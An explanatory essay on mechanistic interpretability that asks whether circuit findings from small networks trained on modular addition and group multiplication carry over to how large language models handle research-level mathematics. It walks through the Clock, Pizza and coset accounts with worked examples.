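# Do findings about arithmetic circuits carry over to abstract mathematical concepts in AI?

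## What is being asked, and what carrying over would mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by studying the computations inside it. The field exists because people decide how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, and training then sets the parameters, often billions of numbers, that determine what the network does.

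In one of the field's most celebrated results, researchers trained a small network to add modulo a prime and found that it used a compact procedure that turns addition into rotation around a circle. Modular addition works like addition on a clock face, which is modulo 12, so five hours after nine is two. A small network trained from scratch on a single task is called a toy network. The systems that now produce research mathematics are pretrained models, which are large language models trained on broad text rather than on the task under study. Does the success in explaining a toy network's addition give any reason to expect similar success with the concepts that pretrained models use in advanced mathematics?

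The question has become practical. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 preprints, produced largely by a model it has not released. They cover 372 groups of results, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, and the company withdrew three of the preprints a day later over a sign error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. On 26 October the company claimed to have solved three more long-standing problems, including one with a proof that the physicists' Yang–Mills theory exists. It is withholding that 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics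 does not add up*.

A Lean check establishes that a conclusion follows, but it doesn't show which idea made the proof work or how the model arrived at it. We could look for both inside these systems if their internals were as readable as the toy adder's.

### Inside a transformer

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its first step replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In a small research model the list might be 1,000 numbers long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes two updates and adds them on:

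h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ−1) is the state after the previous layer, Attn is the contribution of the attention heads, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is the contribution of the neurons. The neurons act on h′(ℓ), the state after the attention update. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token. Because each layer adds to a running total, an analyst can write the final vector as a sum of contributions and ask what each component contributed.

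Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens so far and copies across a mixture of their contents in proportion to those weights. Neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in that position's vector, passes the sum through a nonlinear function and adds the result back to the vector. Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, though Barez and colleagues caution that this is still a hypothesis for large language models.

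A circuit is a subset of the network's connected components that carries out the computation for one task. The standard example is the induction circuit, which uses two attention heads to complete repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, a model should predict C. A head in an early layer adds information to each position about the token just before it, so the position of C contains information about B. At the second B, a later head attends to that position and raises the score of C. To measure how much of a behaviour a circuit explains, researchers replace the activations outside the circuit with activations from an altered input. The share of the full model's performance that remains is the circuit's faithfulness. Barez and colleagues write that, in practice, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour, leaving the rest unexplained.

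A feature is a direction, or some other simple structure, in a model's activation space that represents one property or concept. For example, researchers have found a direction tied to refusing requests. According to Barez and colleagues, a feature's strength should predict the presence of the concept, and changing the feature should change the model's behaviour to match. Steering uses this causal link. Adding the refusal direction to the activations, for instance, makes the model refuse more. Researchers have treated character traits similarly, and *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) gives the example of reading sycophancy from activations along a direction. Successful steering does not show that the refusal direction alone accounts for how the model handles refusal.

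A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether some piece of information can be read from them. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) trained probes on networks that had learned to compose permutations. They tested whether the activations distinguished pairs of even permutations from other pairs, which the networks' training data did not label. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

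Activation patching goes after that further point. The analyst runs the model on "3 + 5 =", replaces the output of one component with what the same component produced on "3 + 4 =", and watches the answer. If the model moves from 8 towards 7, the component carried information about the second number. As a formula,

effect of component S = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

where M is some measure of the output, such as the score of "8" minus the score of "7". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) classes patching and steering together as tests of a hypothesis about mechanism, which is a good way to think of them: somebody has to have the hypothesis first.

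Sparse autoencoders help researchers find candidates. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. For activations 1,000 numbers long, it might learn 8,000 features and allow 32 to be active on any one token. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what those texts have in common. The names can mislead, since many of the extracted features have no causal role.

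Barez and colleagues use "concept" for any distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and they allow that a network may have concepts for which people have no description. A feature is the network's encoding of a concept. Research-level concepts are a narrower class, made up of notions in current mathematics that get their meaning from their role in theorems and proofs. For example, a space is compact when every collection of open sets that covers it has a finite subcollection that also covers it. Mathematicians care about compactness because it lets a proof replace infinitely many conditions with finitely many. Class field towers, from algebraic number theory, are even further from simple addition. An OpenAI model used them in May 2026 to disprove an eighty-year-old conjecture of Erdős about unit distances, as Park recounts in *Automation Without Understanding*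 (2026).

### Mechanism, method and expectation

The claim that the arithmetic findings carry over to advanced mathematics could mean three things. It could mean that the model also uses its addition circuit when it reasons about class fields. It could mean that patching, probes and sparse autoencoders, which worked on arithmetic, will also work on advanced mathematics. Or it could mean only that some compact, readable structure exists inside the model, whatever it looks like and whether or not today's tools can find it.

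Reuse of a mechanism is the most specific of these claims, and it can be tested fairly directly. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) takes the circuit for one task and measures its faithfulness on another. In the smaller models of the open Qwen3 family, circuits transferred strongly between two task sets labelled MATH and MATH-S, but transfer between the parsing tasks was limited in both directions. So tasks that seem closely related do not always share a mechanism, and arithmetic is much less closely related to an abstract concept such as compactness.

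Whether two circuits count as the same also depends on the kind of correspondence required. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates five kinds of correspondence between components of different models. They may perform the same function, sit at the same depth, emerge at the same stage of training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space. Components can match in one of these ways but not another. Across nine training runs for each of four model sizes, Trott found that heads attending to the previous token emerged at about the same stage, after roughly two billion tokens of text, but their location in the network varied considerably more. For the question about mathematics, the relevant kinds are function and connections, so a rotation circuit that sits two layers higher in another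 model still counts as the same circuit.

Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between weak universality, where separately trained models converge on the same algorithms, and strong universality, where their internal representations converge too. They find decent support for the weak version and less for the strong one. If only the weak version holds, they argue, insights from one model may apply only to its family and its task. But even strong universality would concern different models on similar tasks. For findings about arithmetic to carry over to advanced mathematics, they would also have to hold across very different kinds of task.

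A claim in any one of these three senses can be true while the other two are false. For example, a model writing a number theory proof may well reuse its modular addition circuit whenever it needs a remainder, but handle the proof's central concept through a sprawling mechanism that no tool can isolate and nobody could interpret. In that case, the circuit has carried over but explains almost nothing of interest about how the model wrote the proof.

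The tools could also work without revealing any readable structure. Interventions on the central concept would have exactly the effects analysts predicted, but the analysts would find hundreds of small rules with no overall order. Something close to this has already happened with ordinary arithmetic in pretrained models, where researchers applied the standard tools and found a bag of heuristics, many simple rules whose small contributions add up to the answer.

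The expectation could also be right independently of the arithmetic findings. A model might contain a small mechanism for handling the concept of compactness that is unrelated to any arithmetic circuit and that current tools miss. Most methods for discovering circuits explain how a model produces one particular token, and Barez and colleagues note that computations unfolding over many tokens remain hard to isolate and summarise. These methods therefore suit modular sums, whose answers are one token long, better than proofs, which take many tokens.

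This makes negative results hard to interpret. Kvinge and colleagues found no sign that their small networks treat the identity element as special (for addition, this is zero, since adding it leaves any number unchanged). They could not tell whether the networks had never learned about it or their tests were not sensitive enough to detect it.

### The hopeful argument

The case for optimism has four premises.

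1. Toy networks trained on arithmetic learn compact algorithms that people can read.
2. The pressures in training that produce those algorithms also act on pretrained models.
3. Advanced mathematics has enough structure for compact solutions to exist.
4. Analysts can recognise such a solution when they come across it.

Premises 1 to 3 give reason to expect that readable structure exists, and premise 4 adds that people could find it. The argument doesn't assume that models reuse circuits, so showing that they do topology without their addition circuits would not refute it.

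Kvinge and colleagues hold a narrower version of this hope. They trained networks to predict the operation of a group, which is a set with a well-behaved way of combining its elements, such as addition modulo 100. They cite the earlier analyses of modular arithmetic and permutation composition as precedent, and report traces of algebraic structure that was not explicit in the training data. They suggest that researchers could use even small trained networks to learn about new mathematical objects. A network trained on a single group is very different from a general language model, but their argument does not require the two to have anything in common.

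For pretrained models, then, much depends on the premise about shared training pressures. These pressures are mainly weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and a bias in the optimisation itself towards simpler solutions. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes their effect on transformers trained from scratch on symbolic reasoning tasks. The network first memorises its training examples. Much later, a more efficient circuit that also works on unseen cases gradually takes over, and accuracy on those cases jumps. This delayed jump is called grokking.

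Some of the findings that Pan and colleagues collect suggest that large models go through a similar transition during large-scale pretraining, but at different times in different domains. The transition comes faster when the training data contain many facts that follow from other facts, relative to the number stated outright, and ordinary text often has too few of these derived facts to trigger it. So the pressure is probably real, but its effect may be incomplete in any given domain. Mathematical writing could be a favourable case because so much of it consists of derived facts, but that is speculation.

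The least controversial premise, at least on its face, is that advanced mathematics has enough structure. Kvinge and colleagues note that the three axioms defining a group cover everything from modular arithmetic to the "monster", a group with about 10^53 elements. Mathematicians adopt a concept because it handles many cases at once, which is also roughly what makes a solution concise. As a rule of thumb, Kvinge and colleagues propose that a small network tends to learn a property when encoding it gives a simpler solution across many instances of the training task. The concept of compactness greatly simplifies topology, but the premise doesn't establish whether it also simplifies predicting the next token in mathematical text.

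The premise about recognition may be the weakest. Park points out that researchers could decode the toy adder only because they already knew Fourier analysis, the mathematics of breaking a function into waves, and recognised it. Kvinge and colleagues say that they too knew beforehand which algebraic properties they were looking for, and they name extracting insights one does not already have as the most significant technical challenge for their programme. Analysts looking for an established concept such as compactness at least know what they are after, but to find an idea that a model has formed on its own, they would have to recognise something nobody has seen before.

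### The sceptical argument

The case against needs only two premises.

1. Pretrained models use heuristics even for arithmetic.
2. Research-level concepts lack the properties that made arithmetic readable.

A heuristic here is a simple rule that responds to one pattern in the input and favours answers compatible with it. If pretrained models add using many such rules, then the finding from toy networks does not carry over even to addition in a language model, which is about the closest case there is. There would then seem to be little reason to expect the finding to carry over to class field towers.

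Pan and colleagues hold a moderate form of the premise about heuristics, concluding that language models often take shortcuts instead of reasoning step by step. In one study they describe, models solving arithmetic problems without writing down steps treated operations as if order never mattered, even where it does, and performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises. In another, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) moved a model from guessing by surface plausibility to retrieving the intermediate facts in sequence, so models do not necessarily keep relying on heuristics after further training.

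Arithmetic is the easiest domain to study, but it may not be representative, so generalising from it to harder domains is also uncertain. If a model moves from memorised patterns to general procedures separately in each domain, it could use rough rules for sums, where such rules get many answers right, and more orderly methods in a field where rough rules get hardly any right. The reverse is equally possible.

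The other premise concerns the advantages analysts had with the toy adder. Addition modulo 100 has 10,000 possible inputs, each with a single right answer, and a researcher can run every one. The relevant theory was also old and well understood. By contrast, nobody can list all the inputs on which a model ought to use the concept of compactness, and a model that uses it well does so over pages of argument, along with a dozen other notions.

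Park comes closest to arguing this, emphasising size and missing theory. Frontier models are many orders of magnitude larger than the toy network, and existing tools find fragments (a circuit here, a feature there) without explaining what sort of mathematical object the whole model is. As stated, this is a claim about what analysts can do at present, and better theory might overturn it. A harder-line sceptic would say that the obstacle lies in the concepts, or in how networks encode them, and would point to the possibility, left open by Barez and colleagues, of network concepts with no natural human description. Only this harder version casts doubt on whether readable structure exists. Someone persuaded by Park's version, which casts doubt on the method, could reasonably respond by funding mathematicians and building better tools, which is more or less what Park recommends.

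Both sides can accept the results on toy networks, but they disagree about pretrained models. The finding of heuristics in those models weakens one claim in particular, that the pressures behind compact algorithms carry over to large-scale training. How much it weakens that claim depends on whether the models rely only on heuristics, even in arithmetic, or whether the heuristics build on shared and more orderly mechanisms.

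## The algorithm recovered from modular addition

A recovered algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that researchers have shown, by intervening on a network, to account for its answers across the whole task. They have to intervene because many procedures give the same answers. If a network has learned to do addition modulo 113 perfectly, the formula (a + b) mod 113 and a table of all 12,769 sums both predict its outputs, but neither shows how the network computes them. To support a claim about how it does, researchers must find the procedure's intermediate quantities in the network's activations, then show that removing or altering them changes the network's answers in the way the procedure implies.

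The extra work gives a reason to trust the network on inputs nobody has tried. As *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues, a network with a general procedure can be expected to handle unseen cases as long as that procedure controls its outputs. A formula that merely fits past outputs doesn't justify this expectation, since a network that had memorised those outputs would match the formula equally well.

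### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, recovered an algorithm of this kind from a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons. It read inputs of the form "a b =" and answered at the equals sign. They trained it on about 3,800 pairs, 30 per cent of those possible, and tested it on the rest.

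The algorithm places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle once, as on a clock face, and with k = 2 they go round twice. The network then takes four steps.

1. It looks up the coordinates of a on the circle, cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and those of b.
2. It combines products of these coordinates to get the coordinates of a + b, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
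3. For each candidate answer c, it rotates the result back by the angle of c and takes the cosine, which is 1 if the rotation ends exactly where the circle starts.
4. It adds up these cosines over several frequencies and picks the candidate with the highest total.

As a formula,

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

In the trained network, each frequency also has its own weight. Rotation wraps around automatically, so the network doesn't need to check whether the sum has passed p.

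For p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the right answer is 9 − 7 = 2. With k = 1, 5 is at an angle of about 257 degrees, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 is at about 206 degrees, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give (−0.22, 0.97) for the sum, which is the position of 2. The scores for each candidate are as follows.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
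| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, 2 scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours 1 and 3. Each of the other frequencies also gives some wrong candidates scores close to the correct one, but these are different candidates, so using all three frequencies increases the margin to 3.5. The problem is much worse for a modulus of 113, where any single frequency gives two wrong candidates a score of 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. A little noise in the network would be enough to confuse them with the correct answer.

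### What the ablations showed

Nanda and colleagues found sines and cosines throughout the network. The vectors for the 113 numbers consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The matrix that turns neuron activations into output scores had only ten important directions, a sine and a cosine for each of these five frequencies. Along those directions, the sine or cosine of the summed angle explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' activations.

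To test whether the network actually uses the waves, the team also ran ablations, which delete part of a network's computation and measure the effect on the loss, a penalty that shrinks as the network puts more probability on the right answer. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. Removing the ten directions from the neuron activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly among 113 answers (about 4.7).

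The most persuasive of these results is that the network improved when reduced to the five frequencies. The rest was apparently noise, since removing it should have hurt performance if the five frequencies had only approximated some messier procedure. The scoring formula also explained 95 per cent of the variance in the output scores.

The account gave less detail on how the neurons carry out the multiplication. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted trigonometric formulas, which left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss by 3 per cent, but the formulas did not explain why hundreds of imprecise neurons add up to a precise answer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explained this in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* for a simpler network without attention, trained on the full table for p = 23. Each of its 512 neurons settled on one frequency, and together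 they covered all 11 possible frequencies for that modulus. A single neuron's signal is noisy, but neurons with the same frequency have phases (the starting points of their waves) spread evenly round the circle, so their errors cancel when the output layer adds the signals.

He and colleagues describe this as majority voting. One formula, with a frequency and a phase to fill in, gives every neuron's contribution, and a theorem explains why the vote gives the correct answer. The formula and the theorem distinguish this from a bag of heuristics, though the two sound a lot alike.

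### How training gets there

This network's test accuracy stayed low until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump known as grokking. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they looked for it in earlier snapshots of the network. They computed one loss using only the five frequencies and another, on the training pairs, with those frequencies removed.

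For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training data without using the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it built the rotation circuit, but its test performance hardly changed. Weight decay then removed the memorised solution, and test accuracy jumped during this cleanup. Networks trained without weight decay or another form of regularisation never showed this jump. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together, so test performance did not lag.

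The sudden jump in accuracy therefore hid a gradual process, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to detect a capability while it forms. But as Barez and colleagues note, the measures that reveal such a process usually come from analyzing the finished mechanism, and researchers then apply them to earlier snapshots of the model. Someone who didn't already know about the five frequencies would have seen only flat accuracy before the jump.

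Structure may be present even earlier, or in networks that never learn to add. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained on so many wrong labels that their accuracy was 0.40 per cent. Their weights still contained phases in nearly the right relation to one another, and idealised networks built from those phases reached 95.8 per cent. Some of that accuracy must come from the idealisation, since the analysts supplied clean waves of the correct form. Still, the result sharply separates the algorithm from the outputs, because no description fitted to those outputs would have included addition.

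None of this explains why training finds waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a solution made of Fourier features could exist without training ever finding it. He et al. partly explain why training finds one in their simple network. Within each neuron, the frequency that starts out largest and best aligned comes to dominate, so the random starting weights determine which frequencies a neuron uses. Two runs can therefore follow the same procedure with different frequencies.

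### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks can also differ in the procedure they use. They called the rotation algorithm the Clock and trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. One kind had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed the attention weights at a constant, so attention could only add the two numbers' vectors. The second kind learned to add well, but it used a previously undescribed procedure, which they called the Pizza.

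The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circles and takes the midpoint between a and b. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b, so the network can find the answer by working out which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint. It does not need to multiply coordinates, since absolute values are enough and neurons compute those easily. The score for one frequency is

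|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the Clock score, and the first is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When a and b lie nearly opposite each other, the midpoint falls close to the centre and the slices are hard to tell apart. In the example with 5 and 4 modulo 7, the right answer scores 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 at the three frequencies, instead of 1 at each. Its total of 1.75 is still the highest, with the next-highest answers at 0.22, but the margin is less than half the Clock's.

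Zhong and colleagues could therefore test the two formulas against each other. On isolated circles in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the output scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent, which might have seemed a good fit if only the Clock had been tested. Cut down to its three main circles, the constant-attention network got 91.4 per cent of sums right, with errors that depended on the difference between a and b, while the ordinary network still got all of them right.

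Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions and found a fairly sharp boundary between Pizza and Clock, which wider networks needed more attention to cross. Most of their runs fitted neither algorithm neatly. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers passed their strict test for circular number vectors, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The others arranged their numbers along lines or in looping curves, and the team left most of the analysis for later. Some may be less unusual than they look, since plotting waves of different frequencies against each other also produces looping curves. Even so, it is sobering that so many networks with perfect accuracy on such a small task fell outside the two known algorithms.

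### One algorithm or several

If small networks learn unrelated procedures from the same data, explaining one network may do little to explain another. However, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and Pizza procedures are two implementations of one abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem.

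The Chinese remainder theorem lets one find a number from its remainders. Suppose an unknown number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers 3, 10, 17 and so on fit the first condition, 10, 23, 36 and so on fit the second, and only 10 fits both. Each of these sequences is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors from which to form cosets, so McCracken and colleagues introduced approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together when the circle is rearranged to suit a given frequency. Each neuron in the first layer responds only to answers in one such set. The network combines several frequencies to find the answer that belongs to all the sets.

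In the table for p = 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6, and frequency 3 gives them to 0, 2 and 4. Only 2 gets a positive score from all three frequencies.

McCracken and colleagues' account is specific enough to make predictions that could have failed, whereas a loose enough description could make almost any two procedures look alike. They proved that a network can achieve a comfortable margin with a number of frequencies that grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and then found logarithmic growth in practice over a wide range of moduli. Their experiments covered transformers and plain networks of one to four layers. In the first layer, they could describe a neuron's input well as one wave in a plus one wave in b, without products. Nanda and colleagues had needed products, but they were fitting the neurons' outputs, which may account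 for part of the difference.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared Clock and Pizza directly in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025, published at ICLR 2026). They trained networks modulo 59 with four architectures: ordinary attention, constant attention, and two without attention, one that added the number vectors and one that placed them side by side. They grouped the neurons by frequency and treated each group as a single object. Each of the 3,481 input pairs gives one point, whose coordinates are the inputs to the neurons in the group, and the points together form a shape.

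Their theorem predicts this shape from the neurons' phases. If each neuron has the same phase for a as for b, the points form a flat disc, the shape the Pizza implies. If the two phases are independent, the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Under the theorem's assumptions, the circle that the Clock requires at this stage cannot occur.

The researchers checked the phases by recording which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most, since equal phases put that pair near the diagonal where a = b. They checked the shapes by computing Betti numbers, which count connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. A disc has one piece and no loops, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and a hollow. The phase results cover 703 one-hidden-layer networks in the main text and 703 networks of each architecture in the appendices, which would make 2,812 in total. The Betti numbers come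 from 100 random starts for each model with one, two or three layers.

Both kinds of attention mostly produced discs in the first layer. The example Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released did too, which is hard to explain if the two start with different computations. The phase results for the two attention types differed by roughly 0.02 to 0.03 on a statistical measure of the distance between distributions, and each differed from the side-by-side network by at least 0.17. The side-by-side network learned the torus, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count it as part of the same family because flattening a torus in the right way gives the disc.

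They also recomputed Zhong and colleagues' older measures, and the two attention types still differ widely on average in gradient symmetry, which compares how the output responds to small changes in a and in b. The distance between them was 0.78, which they call a very strong difference, although individual networks overlap. A more careful reading is that both types start from much the same disc, and that ordinary attention moves the computation some way towards a true product. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues report something similar in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*. They find Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like terms in later layers and output scores, whichever kind of attention the network has.

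There is therefore good evidence that networks share one abstract algorithm, at least when their neurons follow these waves, but weaker evidence that they share identical circuits. Nanda and colleagues' scoring formula still describes the network they studied, and the ablations that support it still hold. The most doubtful part of their account is the claim that attention does much of the multiplication in the early step.

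### What made the task readable

All of these analyses relied on the same four conditions.

1. The complete table of inputs is small enough to run.
2. Each input has exactly one correct answer.
3. Each number is a single token in a fixed position, and the answer appears at a single position.
4. The analysts already knew the relevant mathematics.

Besides making testing thorough, the complete table let the analysts find the waves by taking Fourier transforms over every number or every pair of numbers. The discs and tori are likewise shapes formed by all 3,481 pairs at once. Each input had one correct answer, so researchers knew which score should be highest and could judge an ablation without arguing about what counts as a good response. Because the tokens were fixed, nobody had to work out which words expressed the number a, or where in a long text the network had finished adding.

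Multiplication modulo a prime, a related task, best shows why it matters to know the mathematics. Earlier researchers had trained transformers on it and reported that the networks used "all frequencies", with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyses such a transformer using waves suited to multiplication. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so one can multiply by adding exponents: 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A single wave in the exponents spreads evenly over all the ordinary frequencies, so an analyst who looked only at those would see no clear pattern even if the network had a simple structure.

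But the analysts did not need to know the algorithm itself in advance. The Pizza algorithm was new when Zhong and colleagues worked it out. McCracken and colleagues had expected the ordinary Chinese remainder theorem, and they widened the idea of a coset only after finding networks that relied on frequencies unrelated to the factors of the modulus. In both cases the unfamiliar procedure was made of familiar waves, so recognising it was much easier than recognising an idea with unfamiliar parts. However, McCracken and colleagues do not know why one-layer networks without learned number vectors use about half as many frequencies as the modulus, while networks with such vectors or another layer use only a handful.

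## From addition to abstract algebra in small networks

Addition modulo 113 is a group operation, and researchers have trained similar small networks on the operations of many other groups. These tasks are more abstract, but they share most of the features that made the modular addition network interpretable, including a finite table of inputs with one right answer each. If the findings about addition carry over to any other mathematics, they should carry over to these groups.

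### Groups, cosets and matrices

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The operation must be associative, meaning that (ab)c equals a(bc). One element, the identity, leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, and each element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The numbers 0 to 6 form a group under addition modulo 7, where the identity is 0 and the inverse of 2 is 5.

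Order doesn't matter in addition, but it can matter when we rearrange objects. Three objects in a row have six permutations: one leaves every object in place, three swap two objects, and two are cycles that move all three. Here ab means "do b, then a". If a swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, and b swaps those in places 2 and 3, then ab moves the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1. Doing a before b gives the reverse cycle.

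A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group under the same operation. Combining every element of a subgroup with one fixed element gives a coset. For example, among the six permutations of three objects, the two that don't move the object in place 1 form a subgroup. Its cosets sort the six permutations into three pairs, according to where they send that object.

A group representation assigns a matrix to each element, so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. If we put the three objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation becomes a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix describes. The sign is a one-dimensional group representation that assigns −1 to each of the three swaps and 1 to the other permutations. Neither of these group representations splits into smaller ones, so mathematicians call them irreducible.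 For modular addition, the irreducible group representations correspond to the frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their network.

### Scoring candidates by the trace

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use these matrices to combine elements of any finite group. On their account, the network looks up the matrices of a and b, multiplies them to get the matrix of ab, and then scores each candidate answer c by

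score(c) = tr ρ(abc⁻¹)

Here ρ is the group representation and tr is the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. Since c⁻¹ undoes c, the product is the identity matrix when c is the right answer, and the identity, which changes nothing, has the largest trace. A rotation by an angle θ has trace 2cos θ, so for modular addition the formula gives twice the Clock score.

For the two swaps above, the right answer is the cycle ab. The identity matrix has trace 2, a cycle is a rotation by 120 degrees with trace −1, and a swap is a reflection with trace 0.

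| Candidate c | What remains, abc⁻¹ | Trace | Sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cycle ab | Nothing | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The reverse cycle | A cycle | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave everything alone | A cycle | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any of the three swaps | A swap | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The sign alone cannot determine the answer because it gives two wrong candidates the same score as the right one. But adding it to the trace increases the right answer's lead from 2 to 3.

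Chughtai and colleagues tested the account mainly on the 120 permutations of five objects, using a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The traces of two group representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in its output scores. These were the sign representation and the four-dimensional "standard" representation, the five-object counterpart of the triangle. Keeping only the part of the scores that these traces explained lowered the test loss by 70 per cent, much as Nanda and colleagues' network improved when they reduced it to five frequencies. Deleting the part of the neurons' activations that carried the matrix of ab in the standard representation raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for guessing uniformly among the 120 answers.

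The evidence for the multiplication step was weaker. The matrix of ab accounted for only 11.3 per cent of the variance in the neurons devoted to the standard representation, and most of the rest came from the separate matrices of a and b. Deleting the parts for a and b did not harm performance, so the network was apparently using the small part for ab. But Chughtai and colleagues did not fully explain how neurons that can only add their inputs and cut off negative values could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices.

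They fitted the same scheme to networks with and without attention, trained on seven groups. The choice and number of group representations varied with a network's random starting weights. They concluded that the evidence favours weak universality over strong universality.

### The same networks explained by cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up for permutations of five and six objects but came to a different conclusion. In their account, each neuron helps to rule out some possible answers by testing where the product sends a particular object, and the neurons do not multiply matrices.

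In a three-object version of the circuit, one neuron tests whether ab sends the object in place 1 to place 2. It receives one number from b, which is 2, 0 or −2 depending on whether b sends that object to place 1, 2 or 3. It receives another from a, which is −2, 0 or 2 depending on whether a fills place 2 from place 1, 2 or 3. The two numbers cancel exactly when b leaves the object in the place from which a fills place 2. In the running example, b leaves the object in place 1 and a moves it from there to place 2, so the sum is 2 − 2 = 0 and the neuron does not activate.

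If the sum is positive, the neuron fires and lowers the score of every permutation that sends the object in place 1 to place 2. The neuron is also inactive when the sum is negative, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to handle those cases. Each of the neuron's two inputs depends only on where a permutation sends one object or which object it brings to one place, so both inputs are constant on cosets. With five objects, there are 25 tests of whether a permutation sends a given object to a given place, and the results together identify any of the 120 permutations.

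Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six, and compared every neuron with every subgroup. More than 99.2 per cent of the neurons concentrated at least partly on the cosets of some subgroup, and most did so almost perfectly. The team also made some changes to the circuit that should break the cancellation and others that should not. Reversing the sign of one input reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100 per cent. Replacing the neurons' usual cut-off with an absolute value, which lets a single neuron respond to both positive and negative sums, reduced the loss further. They argue that the trace account gives no reason to expect that improvement.

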